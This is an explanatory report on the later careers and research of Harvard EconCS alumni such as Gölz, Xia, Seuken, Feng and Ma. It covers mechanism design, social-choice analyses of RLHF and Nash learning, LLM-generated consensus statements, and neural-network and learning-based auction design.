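# Notable alumni of the Harvard EconCS group and their later work

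## Who are the group's alumni, and where did they go?

The Economics and Computer Science (EconCS) group is a research group in Harvard University's engineering school. Its members use algorithms, optimisation and machine learning to study auctions, matching markets, elections and other systems whose participants have their own interests. David Parkes founded the group after he joined Harvard as an assistant professor in July 2001, having just finished a doctorate on auctions at the University of Pennsylvania. According to his September 2026 curriculum vitae, his main post since October 2023 has been dean of the engineering school (Parkes, 2026). The group's website names no head and lists five faculty members: Parkes, Yiling Chen, Milind Tambe, Ariel Procaccia and Yannai Gonczarowski, who also holds a post in economics.

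Much of the group's work rests on mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of an auction, market or vote so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. A standard example is the second-price auction, in which bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a painting at $100. If the best rival bid is $80 and she bids $100, she wins, pays $80 and gains $20. She would also have paid $80 if she had bid $90 or $150, and she would have lost the painting if she had bid $70. If the best rival bid is $120, she could win by bidding $130, but she would pay $120 for something worth $100 to her. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does, so she can never gain by misstating her value. Economists call such rules strategyproof. An auction in which the winner pays her own bid is not strategyproof, because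 a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing even if she wins, so she has to guess what the others will do and bid below her value.

The other theory behind the group's work is social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, call it "the mathematical study of voting". Three voters are enough to show why it needs mathematics. Suppose they rank three options as follows:

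- Voter 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Voter 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Voter 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no option beats both of the others. If the three vote in rounds, whoever sets the order picks the winner. C wins if A faces B first and the survivor faces C, while A wins if B faces C first. Voters can also gain by misrepresenting their preferences. In the order that ends in C, voter 1 gets her worst option if she votes honestly. If she instead votes for B in the first round, B survives and beats C, giving her her second choice. Voting in rounds is therefore not strategyproof, which makes social choice a problem in mechanism design.

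Computer science is needed partly because good rules can be impossible to carry out by hand, or at all. In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of items as well as single items, and 30 items make more than a billion bundles, too many for anyone to write down a value for each. The auctioneer has to learn what people want from a limited number of questions, which is called preference elicitation, and then search for the best way to divide the items. Some voting rules are also hard to carry out, because finding the winner can take a computer impractically long when there are many candidates.

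### The seven careers

In this report, alumni are people who were doctoral students or postdocs in the group. Visitors and undergraduates who wrote a thesis there are not included because their ties to the group were looser. Harikrishna Narasimhan visited from Bangalore as a student in the autumn of 2014, but he counts as an alumnus only because he returned as a postdoc from 2015 to 2018.

| Name | Tie to Harvard | Adviser | Dates at Harvard | Thesis | First post afterwards | Latest known post |
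|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sven Seuken | Doctoral student | David Parkes | 2006–2011 | *Hidden Markets: Designing Efficient but Usable Market-based Systems* | Assistant professor, University of Zurich | University of Zurich |
| Haoqi Zhang | Doctoral student | David Parkes | 2007–2012 | *Computational Environment Design* | Postdoc, MIT | Northwestern University |
| Lirong Xia | Postdoc | David Parkes (host) | 2011–2013 | Doctorate from Duke | Assistant professor, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Professor, Rutgers University |
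| Hongyao Ma | Doctoral student | David Parkes | 2012–2019 | *Mechanism Design for Coordinating Behavior* | Postdoc, Uber | Columbia Business School |
| Zhe Feng | Doctoral student | David Parkes | 2016–2021 | *Machine Learning-Aided Economic Design* | Research scientist, Google | Google |
| Chara Podimata | Doctoral student | Yiling Chen | Until 2022 | – | – | MIT Sloan School of Management |
| Paul Gölz | Postdoc | Ariel Procaccia (for the doctorate) | 2022 to at least November 2023 | *Social Choice for Social Good* (Carnegie Mellon) | Assistant professor, Cornell University | Assistant professor, Cornell University |

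The latest posts for Xia and Gölz come from records from 2025 and 2026. For the other five, the table lists only the institution, and it would not show a promotion or a very recent move.

Seuken and Zhang overlapped in the group for nearly four years. Seuken went straight to a professorship in Zurich, while Zhang was a postdoc with Rob Miller at MIT before Northwestern hired him. Ma, whose work includes ride-hailing prices, began at Uber, moved to a second postdoc at Caltech and then joined Columbia. Feng held a Google doctoral fellowship and went to work at the company when he finished.

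According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Xia earned his doctorate at Duke University, where Vincent Conitzer supervised him from 2007 to 2011 and his dissertation won the computer science department's prize. He came to Harvard on a National Science Foundation fellowship, one of 20 that the foundation gave that year to new computing researchers. Parkes hosted him, and the two worked with Parkes's student Hossein Azari Soufiani on statistical models of how people rank things. In 2013 Xia turned down a Singaporean research grant of about $2.4 million to go to Rensselaer, where he stayed for eleven years. Since September 2024 he has been a professor at Rutgers and deputy director of DIMACS, a research centre for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science.

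Podimata is the only one of the seven who studied under Chen. The Harvard EconCS Group's older web page, *People*, lists Chen as her adviser, and Parkes sat on her thesis committee in June 2022. That page still lists her and Feng as current students, years after they left. The newer page is similarly out of date for later cohorts, so neither helps much in working out when people left.

### Was Gölz at Harvard?

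Gölz's status as an alumnus takes some work to establish, because he is missing from both the list of postdocs in Parkes's CV and the group's web pages. He wrote his thesis under Procaccia at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and finished in August 2022, with Parkes on the committee. Procaccia's *Alumni* page, which covers his own former students and postdocs, lists Gölz only as a 2022 Carnegie Mellon PhD who now teaches at Cornell. These sources alone suggest that his only ties to Harvard were a committee member and some co-authors.

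Gölz earned his doctorate elsewhere but counts as an alumnus because he was a postdoc in the group. In December 2022, SIGecom, the computing society ACM's special interest group on economics and computation, published *EC Profiles*, a collection of short profiles of researchers looking for faculty jobs. In his profile, Gölz writes, "I'm a postdoc in Harvard's EconCS group". *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023), a policy brief from November 2023 on choosing the members of citizens' assemblies by lot, still lists him as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard's engineering school and announces his move to Cornell for 2024.

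The omissions probably just reflect how Parkes and Procaccia compile their lists. Parkes includes only postdocs he supervised, alone or with a colleague. Procaccia lists each person once, and he lists Gölz for his doctorate.

### Procaccia's return

Procaccia was a postdoc in the group from September 2009 to July 2011. Seuken and Zhang were students there at the time, and Xia arrived the month Procaccia left. Carnegie Mellon then hired Procaccia as an assistant professor. He returned to Harvard as a professor in 2020, according to the biography he supplied for a talk at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics.

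People had been moving between the two universities before that. Nisarg Shah completed his doctorate under Procaccia in 2016 and spent the next year as a postdoc with Parkes at Harvard before going to Toronto. Anson Kahng wrote an undergraduate thesis on kidney exchange under Parkes in 2016, then did his doctorate with Procaccia in Pittsburgh.

After 2020, Carnegie Mellon students began coming to the Harvard group. Greg Kehne started his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and finished it at Harvard in 2023. Kahng returned as a visitor. Bailey Flanigan, first author of the brief on citizens' assemblies, received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2024, but the Harvard group's web page lists her among its own doctoral students. She is an alumna only if one goes by the web page. Gölz was part of the same movement from Carnegie Mellon, which largely explains why the group's alumni now include people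 who work on democratic decisions as well as people who work on auctions.

### Where recent students went

The seven alumni were selected from well-known researchers, so naturally many are professors. Parkes's CV is less selective, since it lists a first position for nearly every doctoral student he has advised. Eleven of those students have leaving dates between December 2023 and November 2026.

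Four of the eleven went first to universities. Tonghan Wang became an assistant professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, while He Sun, Gary Qiurui Ma and Kehang Zhu took postdocs at the Yale, Columbia and Stanford business schools. Six went to companies, one each to Google, Meta, Spotify, the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI companies Exa AI and Scale AI. Hugh Zhang, who joined Scale AI, went on leave before completing his doctorate. The eleventh, Eric Mibuari, became a safety researcher at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation.

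The count depends on whether short stays qualify as first posts. Mibuari and Jamelle Watson-Daniels, who went to Meta, both spent some months as postdocs at Harvard after their degrees. If those months qualify, six people went first to universities and five to companies. With only eleven people, I would not rely on either count.

Earlier students also went into industry. Of the seventeen doctoral students of Parkes who left between 2006 and 2011, nine went first to university research or teaching posts, seven to companies, including Yahoo and Google, and one to Boston University's law school. Thesis subjects have changed more clearly. None of the seventeen earlier theses has artificial intelligence or machine learning in its title, while five of the ten theses by recent leavers have AI, machine learning, deep learning or language models in theirs.

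This covers only Parkes's own students, and the rest of the group may look different. Of the five other postdocs who left him in the same period, three became assistant professors and two joined AI companies. Procaccia lists seven people who were connected to him at Harvard. Five have assistant professorships, one of which starts in 2027, one is a researcher at CNRS, the French national research centre, and only one works for a company. Procaccia gives current posts and Parkes gives first ones, so the lists are not exactly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a student's adviser, and the field that came with the adviser, had a good deal of influence on where the student ended up.

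## What have Gölz, Xia and others contributed to social choice for AI?

Companies that train chatbots often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use many such comparisons to fit a reward function that scores each answer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The people making the comparisons disagree, for instance about how cautious an answer should be, but each answer gets only one score. RLHF therefore combines many people's preferences into one ranking, as an election does.

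If nothing else limits the training, RLHF favours the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons, which is how the Borda voting rule picks a winner. RLHF's inventors had in mind a single typical user whose answers are a little noisy, and did not choose Borda for its merits. RLHF acts as a voting rule because the comparisons come from many different people.

### How much can users lose?

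Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked whether this kind of training at least gives users answers they value on average. They assume that each user values each answer somewhere between 0 and 1, and that users choose between two answers according to the Bradley–Terry model:

probability of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

Here u(x) is the user's value for x, and β determines how steeply the probability rises with the difference in value. With β = 5, a user who values y at 0 chooses x 99% of the time if she values x at 1, and 82% of the time if she values it at 0.3.

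The distortion of a training method is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average value, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half of it. Gölz and his co-authors let the number of comparisons grow without limit, so a shortage of data does not explain the losses they find.

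Suppose that β = 5, and that 35% of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 65% value B at 0.3 and A at 0. B wins about 53% of comparisons, but the average value of A is 0.35 and that of B is only 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, so A is about 1.8 times as good. This happens because comparisons reflect the strength of preferences poorly. A's supporters care more than three times as much as B's, but they choose their favourite 99% of the time, compared with 82% for B's supporters. That difference is too small to make up for there being fewer of them.

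Any method that follows the majority of comparisons picks B here, including RLHF, direct preference optimization (DPO) and Nash learning from human feedback. DPO trains the chatbot on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward, and is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning, which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. With only two answers, it picks the one that wins most comparisons. In the three-voter cycle described earlier, it would give each option a third of the time.

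Some loss is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which a small minority loves one answer and everyone else slightly prefers all the others. They choose the size of the minority so that every pair of answers splits 50–50. The comparisons then contain no clue as to which answer the minority loves, so no method can do better than guess. In the worst case, the distortion of any method is at least

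(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β = 5 and close to β/2 when β is large.

### Why Nash learning does better

The methods give different results when there are more than two answers and training has to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, as it usually does. The following population, adapted from the paper's proof, again has β = 5.

| Answer | Value to 97% of users | Value to the other 3% | Average value | Share of comparisons won against Z |
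|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

Suppose the original chatbot almost never writes Z and training can do little to change that, so the choice is between X and Y. X is worth more than six times as much as Y on average, and it wins 71% of their direct comparisons. But suppose people compare X and Y with Z about 150 times as often as with each other. The scores then depend almost entirely on how each does against Z. Y does slightly better against Z because its few supporters nearly always choose it, so RLHF gives Y the higher score and trains the chatbot to write Y. Nash learning compares X and Y directly and chooses X.

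When the trained chatbot must stay close to the original, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the pairs people see are chosen in certain correlated ways. Without that requirement, RLHF's distortion is between about β and about β²/4 for large β. Nash learning's distortion stays at the unavoidable minimum, about β/2, in all these settings.

The proof for Nash learning is short. Let L be the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve at zero, which is 1/4, and let ℓ be its average slope between 0 and β, which is about 0.099 when β = 5. Because the curve flattens out, the share of comparisons that x wins against y exceeds one half by at most β(L × average value of x − ℓ × average value of y). This bound also holds when x and y are mixtures of answers. The Nash mixture wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted mixture, including the one that users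 would value most, so the bound cannot be negative when x is the Nash mixture and y is the best one. The best mixture is therefore worth at most L/ℓ times as much as the Nash mixture, and no method can guarantee a smaller ratio.

RLHF's exponential losses depend on people comparing answers that the chatbot would rarely write. Developers can avoid this by drawing the pairs from the chatbot itself. Gölz and colleagues don't know how badly RLHF can do in that case, only that it can still do worse than Nash learning. The result is a good reason to choose comparisons carefully, but it does not show that chatbots trained with RLHF have served their users several times worse than they could have.

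The same analysis applies to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and the site fits a Bradley–Terry score to each model. The top model could in principle be much less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one.

### How serious is the problem in practice?

Distortion bounds describe the worst possible population, and distortion may be much lower in real ones. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person and used other ratings to measure the result. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in the group of drinkers it served worst. Their method, which can serve different groups differently, reduced that to 1.08, though four coffees are a much easier case than everything people ask a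 chatbot. In theory, the method achieves the same bound as Nash learning for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. This partly answers an objection to the original paper, that a high average can hide a badly served minority.

The size of the loss also depends on β, which nobody knows for real users. If people choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, as Gölz and colleagues suggest they might, β is about 4.6 and the guarantee for Nash learning is about 2.34.

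A more basic objection is that the calculation needs values that can be compared between people. The example with A and B depends on one group's 1 being more than three times the other group's 0.3. If everyone's favourite answer counted as 1, B would have an average value of 0.65 and A only 0.35, and the majority would be right. The Bradley–Terry model ties strength of feeling to consistency, so someone who often picks her less preferred answer must not care very much. But she might care a great deal and be tired or careless. I find the result convincing as a statement about what comparisons leave out, but less convincing as a measure of how much better off people could be.

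The time people take to choose can supply information that their choices alone lack. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that response times can reveal the population's average preference, even when the users are anonymous and disagree. The standard datasets do not record response times, though adding them would take little effort.

Another approach is to assume more about what people want. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, describe each answer by d features, such as politeness or detail, and assume that a person's value for it is a weighted sum of those features. In older work on distortion, the bounds grow with the number of options, so they are useless for chatbots, which have an astronomical number of possible answers. In this paper, the bounds depend only on d. The best rule that may choose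 at random has a distortion of order √d, while the best rule that always picks a definite winner has a distortion between order d² and order d³. With 100 features, ignoring constant factors, the distortion is roughly 10 for the first rule and at least roughly 10,000 for the second.

The two papers address different questions, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with 2.5, though they look far worse. Ge and her co-authors assume that people report complete and accurate rankings, which don't show how strongly people feel. In the Bradley–Terry model, people's inconsistency partly reveals how strongly they feel.

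### Which principles does reward training break?

Besides average value, social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. In the first part of his Harvard thesis, *New Paradigms in Social Choice* (2025), Daniel Halpern shows that common methods of fitting a reward by minimising a loss, or total error, violate some of the most basic axioms. He had worked on the problem with Luise Ge, Ariel Procaccia and others in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). One axiom is that an answer everybody prefers to another should get the higher score. Reward training can violate even this axiom when the score has to be a weighted sum of features, because changing the weights to rank one pair correctly can worsen the fit on many others. Halpern also argues that any single model has limits when people disagree, however it is trained,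 and proposes using several models that together cover a wider range of preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) gives a precise version of this idea. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, then reward functions with 70% of the total weight should too.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) follow up on these violations in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, which studies how to make this kind of training satisfy the axioms. The other two parts of Halpern's thesis are about voting more generally. One is about learning what people want when each person can judge only a few options, and the other is about liquid democracy, in which voters can hand their vote to someone else.

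### Using a language model to write the options

Gölz's other main contribution instead uses AI to help people make collective decisions. An ordinary vote needs a fixed list of options, but people discussing a topic such as abortion might agree on a position that nobody has written down yet. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish and colleagues, including Gölz, Parkes and Procaccia, use a large language model (LLM) to write the options, aiming for a short list of statements that represents the range of opinion in a group.

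The method puts two kinds of query to the LLM. A discriminative query gives it one person's survey answers and a statement, and asks how highly that person would rate the statement. A generative query gives it a group of people and a number r, and asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. To find five statements for 100 people, the method does the following:

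1. It asks for a statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. It assigns the statement to the 20 people predicted to like it most and sets them aside.
3. It repeats this with the people who remain, until everyone has a statement.

If the LLM answers every query perfectly, the result satisfies an axiom called balanced justified representation. This means that no 20 people all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while all rating their assigned statements below it. To see why, suppose there were such a group, and consider the moment when the method set aside its first member. The whole group was still available, so the LLM could have found their preferred statement. The 20 people who received the statement it chose instead, including that member, must therefore all have rated it at or above that level. This contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group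 rated their assigned statement below it.

No LLM answers the queries perfectly, so the researchers tested how well GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, answered them. In August 2024 they surveyed 100 US residents about abortion, matching the sample to the population by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants answered four open questions, wrote a statement of their own and rated five sample statements from 0 to 6. GPT-4o predicted unseen ratings with an average error of 0.93 points. It was worse at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm for part of that task and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group.

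The final list had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed unease about abortion but supported allowing it in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that people's average rating of their assigned statement was as high as possible. That average was 5.31 out of 6, and only one person rated their assigned statement below 3, the middle of the scale.

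However, GPT-4o did nearly as well when the researchers gave it all the survey answers and asked for five representative statements. That list scored 5.15, and three people rated theirs below 3. The largest group that would have preferred a statement from the other list, in the sense of the axiom, had five people for the main method and nine for the simple prompt, both well short of the 20 needed for a violation. The experiment supports the method, but most of the success seems to come from the LLM, with the procedure adding a little. The procedure's main advantage is that people can check what it is supposed to guarantee.

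The project's first version, in 2023, used only approval or disapproval and tested the queries on existing datasets. A later version included a pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, partly funded by an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI. This was the only time the method was applied to how AI should behave, and the abortion survey later replaced the pilot in the paper.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia wrote the sequel, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), without Gölz. They let users set a total word limit, so that a larger group can get a longer statement, and they prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the LLM's answers get worse. Their system needs only ordinary text, such as drug reviews or comments on a city's plans. It had the highest average score on all four datasets, but GPT-4o assigned the scores because the people who wrote the texts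 were not available to do so. On reviews of an obesity drug, it scored 3.39 on a scale from 1 to 6, against 3.15 for a prompt that included none of the reviews, and the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Xia's theory of voting and its use with AI models

Lirong Xia has mostly worked on the theory behind these applications. Much of this work treats voting as a way to find the correct answer to a question. For example, if three doctors each have a 60% chance of identifying the better of two treatments, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 65% of the time. A voting rule is then a method of statistical estimation, and rules can be compared by how well they use the evidence.

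In *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice* (2014), Xia, Hossein Azari Soufiani and David Parkes added a measure of how bad each wrong decision would be, called a loss. A decision-maker chooses these losses and a model of how the truth produces votes, then picks the decision with the lowest expected loss. The paper is about voting rules, not AI models, but RLHF also estimates scores from noisy votes. However, people comparing chatbot answers may want different things, so there may be no single truth to estimate.

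Xia has studied that case too. With Zhibing Zhao and others, he examined when a set of rankings is enough to identify the groups of voters who produced it. Sometimes it isn't, because quite different groups would produce the same rankings. Gölz and colleagues build on these results to prove that some distortion is unavoidable. This is probably the clearest example of Xia's theory being useful for AI alignment.

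His other main line of theory is about how often voting paradoxes happen. It is easy to construct an example in which three voters' preferences form a cycle, but that does not show that cycles are common in real elections. Xia began a series of papers on the question with *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* in 2020. In smoothed analysis, an adversary sets up the worst situation it can, and random noise then changes the votes slightly. Xia proved that as the number of voters grows, the probability of a cycle either falls exponentially or does not fall to zero at all. If every ranking of three candidates is equally likely, for instance, the probability approaches about 9%. If the noise always favours the same candidate, cycles soon become extremely rare. This work is also pure theory, though one could similarly ask how often high distortion occurs, since distortion is also a worst-case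 measure.

Xia's recent work involves AI models directly. Developers sometimes give a question to several LLMs and have another LLM, the summariser, produce a final answer from theirs. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, including Xia, 2026) studies which models to include. A weaker model can be more useful than a more accurate one if it supplies what the others lack, because the most accurate models may all make the same mistakes or add only information the summariser already has.

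The researchers combined eight LLMs with five prompts each to get 40 sources of answers, then chose five of those sources. Their most successful method adds one source at a time. At each step, it uses 400 questions with known answers to find the model that most improves the summariser's accuracy, then picks the best prompt for that model. On competition mathematics problems turned into multiple-choice questions, the summariser got 65% right with the chosen five sources, 38% with the five most accurate sources, and 66% with all 40. Across six tests, which also covered reasoning about causes and exam questions from many subjects, the method came first in four and second in one.

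The method's gains over the best alternative were usually small, between one and two percentage points in the four tests it won, and choosing the sources took 16,000 calls to the summariser. Another version chooses them without the summariser, by looking only at which answers help to predict the right one, but its results were less consistent. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best, so the figures may not hold for current systems. The method needs questions with known correct answers. It fits Xia's view of voting as a way to find the truth, with LLMs as the voters, but it would not help with the disagreements about values that make RLHF a social choice problem.

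## What have Seuken, Feng and Ma contributed to market design and AI economics?

Researchers can use AI to design or run a market, for instance by training a neural network to set an auction's rules. They can also design markets for what AI produces, such as advertising space in a chatbot's answers. Zhe Feng and Sven Seuken have done both. Hongyao Ma's best-known work applies conventional optimisation to ride-hailing, so it does neither. It is still a good place to start because it assumes that the platform knows what everyone wants, while much of Feng's and Seuken's work is about sellers who don't.

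### Ma's fares for ride-hailing

Suppose a ride-hailing platform asks a driver at 9 pm to take someone from the city centre to a suburb. A concert nearby ends at 9:30, and fares there will jump. If the platform bases each fare only on current local demand, the driver may earn more by declining the trip and waiting.

Ma, Fei Fang and David Parkes designed fares that remove this temptation in *Spatio-Temporal Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (2018). The platform plans all trips over the coming period so that their total benefit is as large as possible. It then works out how much an extra driver would be worth at each place and time, and sets

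fare = cost of the drive + value of a driver at the start − value of a driver at the destination.

Suppose a driver is worth $50 in the city centre at 9 pm, because she can reach the concert in time, and would be worth $10 in the suburb when she arrived there. If either trip costs her $5 to drive, the fare to the suburb is $45. She keeps $40 after costs and ends up somewhere worth another $10, for a total of $50. The fare to the concert hall is only $5, but she would still be worth $50 there, so she has no reason to turn down one trip in the hope of getting the other.

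If a driver declines anyway, the platform makes a new plan from where everyone now is. Accepting every trip is then each driver's best choice as long as the others accept theirs. This is weaker than strategyproofness, under which accepting would be best whatever the others did, but Ma and her co-authors prove that no scheme can achieve strategyproofness along with their other guarantees. A bigger practical difficulty is that the platform must know in advance who will want a ride, what they would pay and where the drivers will be.

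Ma also co-wrote *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022), about drivers who log off together to push fares up. This can leave the drivers worse off, and a minimum fare can reduce the problem. Columbia Business School's page *Hongyao Ma* lists market design as her main subject, and there is no clear sign that she turned to AI in 2025 or 2026.

### Feng's neural network auctions

An auctioneer rarely knows what each bidder would pay, but may know from past sales how widely values vary. In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson worked out how to earn the most from selling a single item in this situation. The problem is much harder with several items. For example, a seller might have one buyer and two items, each equally likely to be worth any amount between 0 and 1 to her. Selling each item for 0.5 earns 0.5 on average. The best strategyproof scheme sells either item for about 0.67 or both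 for about 0.86, and earns about 0.55. Nobody had found the best auction for two buyers and two such items.

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) used neural networks to search for optimal auction designs. Feng's co-authors included Parkes and Harikrishna Narasimhan. The team presented the work at a machine learning conference in 2019, and the *Journal of the ACM* published the full version in 2024.

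Their system, RegretNet, consists of two networks. The first turns the bids into probabilities that each bidder receives each item. The second sets each bidder's payment as a fraction of what she says her expected items are worth, so an honest bidder never expects to pay more than they are worth to her. Nothing in this design makes honesty the best policy, so the researchers measure how far the auction falls short of it. For bidder i,

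regretᵢ = average of [max over v′ of uᵢ(v′) − uᵢ(vᵢ)].

Here vᵢ is her true value, v′ is any value she might report instead, and uᵢ is her gain from a report, given her true value and the other bids. The average is over all the values bidders might have. In the earlier painting auction, a bidder who values the painting at $100 and faces a best rival bid of $80 has no regret under second-price rules. If the winner paid her own bid, her regret would be almost $20, because she could have won with a bid just above $80.

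Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of values for the bidders from the known distribution.
2. For each bidder, search for the most profitable lie by adjusting a false bid again and again in whichever direction raises her gain.
3. Adjust both networks to increase revenue and reduce regret.
4. From time to time, increase the penalty on regret by an amount that depends on how much regret remains.

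In the example with one buyer, RegretNet's auction earned 0.554, slightly more than the 0.550 earned by the best strategyproof auction. It could earn more only because it was not quite strategyproof, though its regret was below 0.001. With two bidders and two items, RegretNet's auction earned 0.878, compared with 0.862 for the best auction found by earlier computer searches. The method also worked with five bidders and ten items, a far larger problem than anyone had solved by hand.

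However, low regret does not guarantee strategyproofness. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) points out that some regret remains and that researchers measure it only by experiment. These experiments search for profitable lies and can miss the most profitable one. Measured regret is also an average, so a few bidders with unusual values might gain much more than that from lying.

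*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) solved this problem with menus. For each bidder, a network uses everyone else's bids to produce a menu of options with prices. The bidder receives whichever option is best for her according to her bid. The second-price auction already works this way, with the menu "the painting for $80, or nothing". Because a bidder's own bid has no effect on her menu, lying can't get her a better option.

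Two bidders may choose the same item, so GemNet's training penalises such clashes. An optimisation program then adjusts prices until none remain. The program checks a grid of possible bids and leaves a safety margin at each point. The margin is large enough to cover the bids between points because there is a limit on how fast the network's output can change. If necessary, the program can raise the price of every conflicting option until the bidder prefers to buy nothing.

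GemNet earned revenue of 0.878 with two bidders and two items, matching the original RegretNet. The better of RegretNet and a successor has since reached 0.908 in this setting, with a little regret. With three bidders and five items, GemNet was ahead, at 3.12 to 2.65. Exact strategyproofness therefore seems to reduce revenue only slightly, though it takes much more computing. GemNet also covers only bidders who want a single item or who value a bundle at the sum of its items' values. RegretNet remains a standard benchmark, for instance in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026).

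### Seuken's auctions that learn during the sale

RegretNet and GemNet need a known distribution of values to train on. A government selling radio licences may hold only one such sale in a decade, and its bidders value licences in combination. A sale of 98 different licences has 2^98 bundles, about 3 × 10^29. Seuken's auctions therefore learn each bidder's values during the sale by asking a limited number of questions. He led the University of Zurich's Computation and Economics Research Group, which closed after he left in 2025.

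Many governments sell licences through a combinatorial clock auction. The auctioneer announces a price for each licence, each bidder names the bundle she wants at those prices, and the auctioneer raises the price of any licence that too many bidders want. Canada's 2014 auction took 108 rounds over 22 working days. Larger price increases would shorten the auction, but they can overshoot and leave licences with the wrong companies.

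Seuken's early designs, including the one in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019), had bidders report what particular bundles were worth to them. This is hard to do, especially at the start, when the auctioneer has to pick bundles more or less at random. In *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023), Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues returned to the familiar question of which bundle a bidder wants at given prices. After each round, their auction trains a separate neural network on each bidder's answers so far. It then uses the networks to predict what the bidders would demand and searches for prices at which that demand would match supply.

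Questions about demand are also limited, because a company that takes a licence at $5 million reveals only that the licence is worth at least that much to it. In *Prices, Bids, Values*, Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024) prove that in some auctions no number of such questions can secure much more than half the achievable value. They therefore ask about demand first and values later. In the second stage, the auction uses the networks to predict the best allocation and asks each bidder what her bundle in it is worth. It uses the networks only to choose the questions, and bases the final allocation on what the bidders have reported.

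When the auction switches stages, it first asks every provisional winner what her bundle is worth, so that it doesn't replace her with someone who values it less. Suppose a licence is worth $10 million to Ann and $6 million to Ben, both have accepted a price of $5 million, and Ann is the provisional winner. If the auctioneer now asks only Ben for his value, his $6 million exceeds the $5 million Ann is known to have accepted, and the licence goes to him. In the most realistic simulation, skipping the questions to provisional winners lowered efficiency by 7.3 percentage points at the switch, and the auction needed 20 more value questions to recover.

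The table shows how much of the achievable value each auction lost on average, with 100 questions per bidder. "Synergies" means that licences are worth more together.

| Simulated sale | Standard clock auction | Learning from demand only | Learning from demand, then values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergies | 9.60% | 1.77% | 0.00% |
| Local synergies | 17.44% | 8.36% | 0.04% |
| Single region | 0.37% | 0.41% | 0.00% |
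| Several regions, modelled on Canada's 2014 auction | 7.53% | 6.94% | 4.81% |

The last row is the most relevant to real sales, and its gain is much smaller than in the two synergy settings. It would still be worth a lot of money, since Canada's auction raised $5.27 billion. But the simulated bidders answer honestly, and the value stage is not strategyproof. Soumalias and his co-authors show that honest answers are an equilibrium only under two further assumptions. This is a reason for caution more than a decisive objection, because the later round of bids in ordinary clock auctions is not strategyproof either.

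Another weakness is that the auction uses the prices most likely to end the sale at once and ignores what a failure would reveal. Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero (2026), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show why this can be slow. In their example, two bidders value an item at 2 and 1, at 4 and 3, or at 6 and 5, with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%, and any price between the two values settles the sale. The price most likely to work is 5, but if it fails, neither bidder wants the item, and the auctioneer can't tell which of the other two cases applies. Trying 5, then 3, then 1 takes 1.85 rounds on average. A first price of about 3.5 is slightly less likely to work, but if it fails, either both bidders want the item or neither does, which identifies the case. This approach takes 1.65 rounds on average.

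Their system learned this strategy by training on complete auctions. On larger standard tests, it chose prices with 300 to 900 times less computation during the auction than an older Bayesian method, but the older method usually needed fewer rounds. The tests covered only bidders who each wanted one particular bundle, so they don't show that the system would improve on Seuken's auctions.

### Letting a language model answer for people

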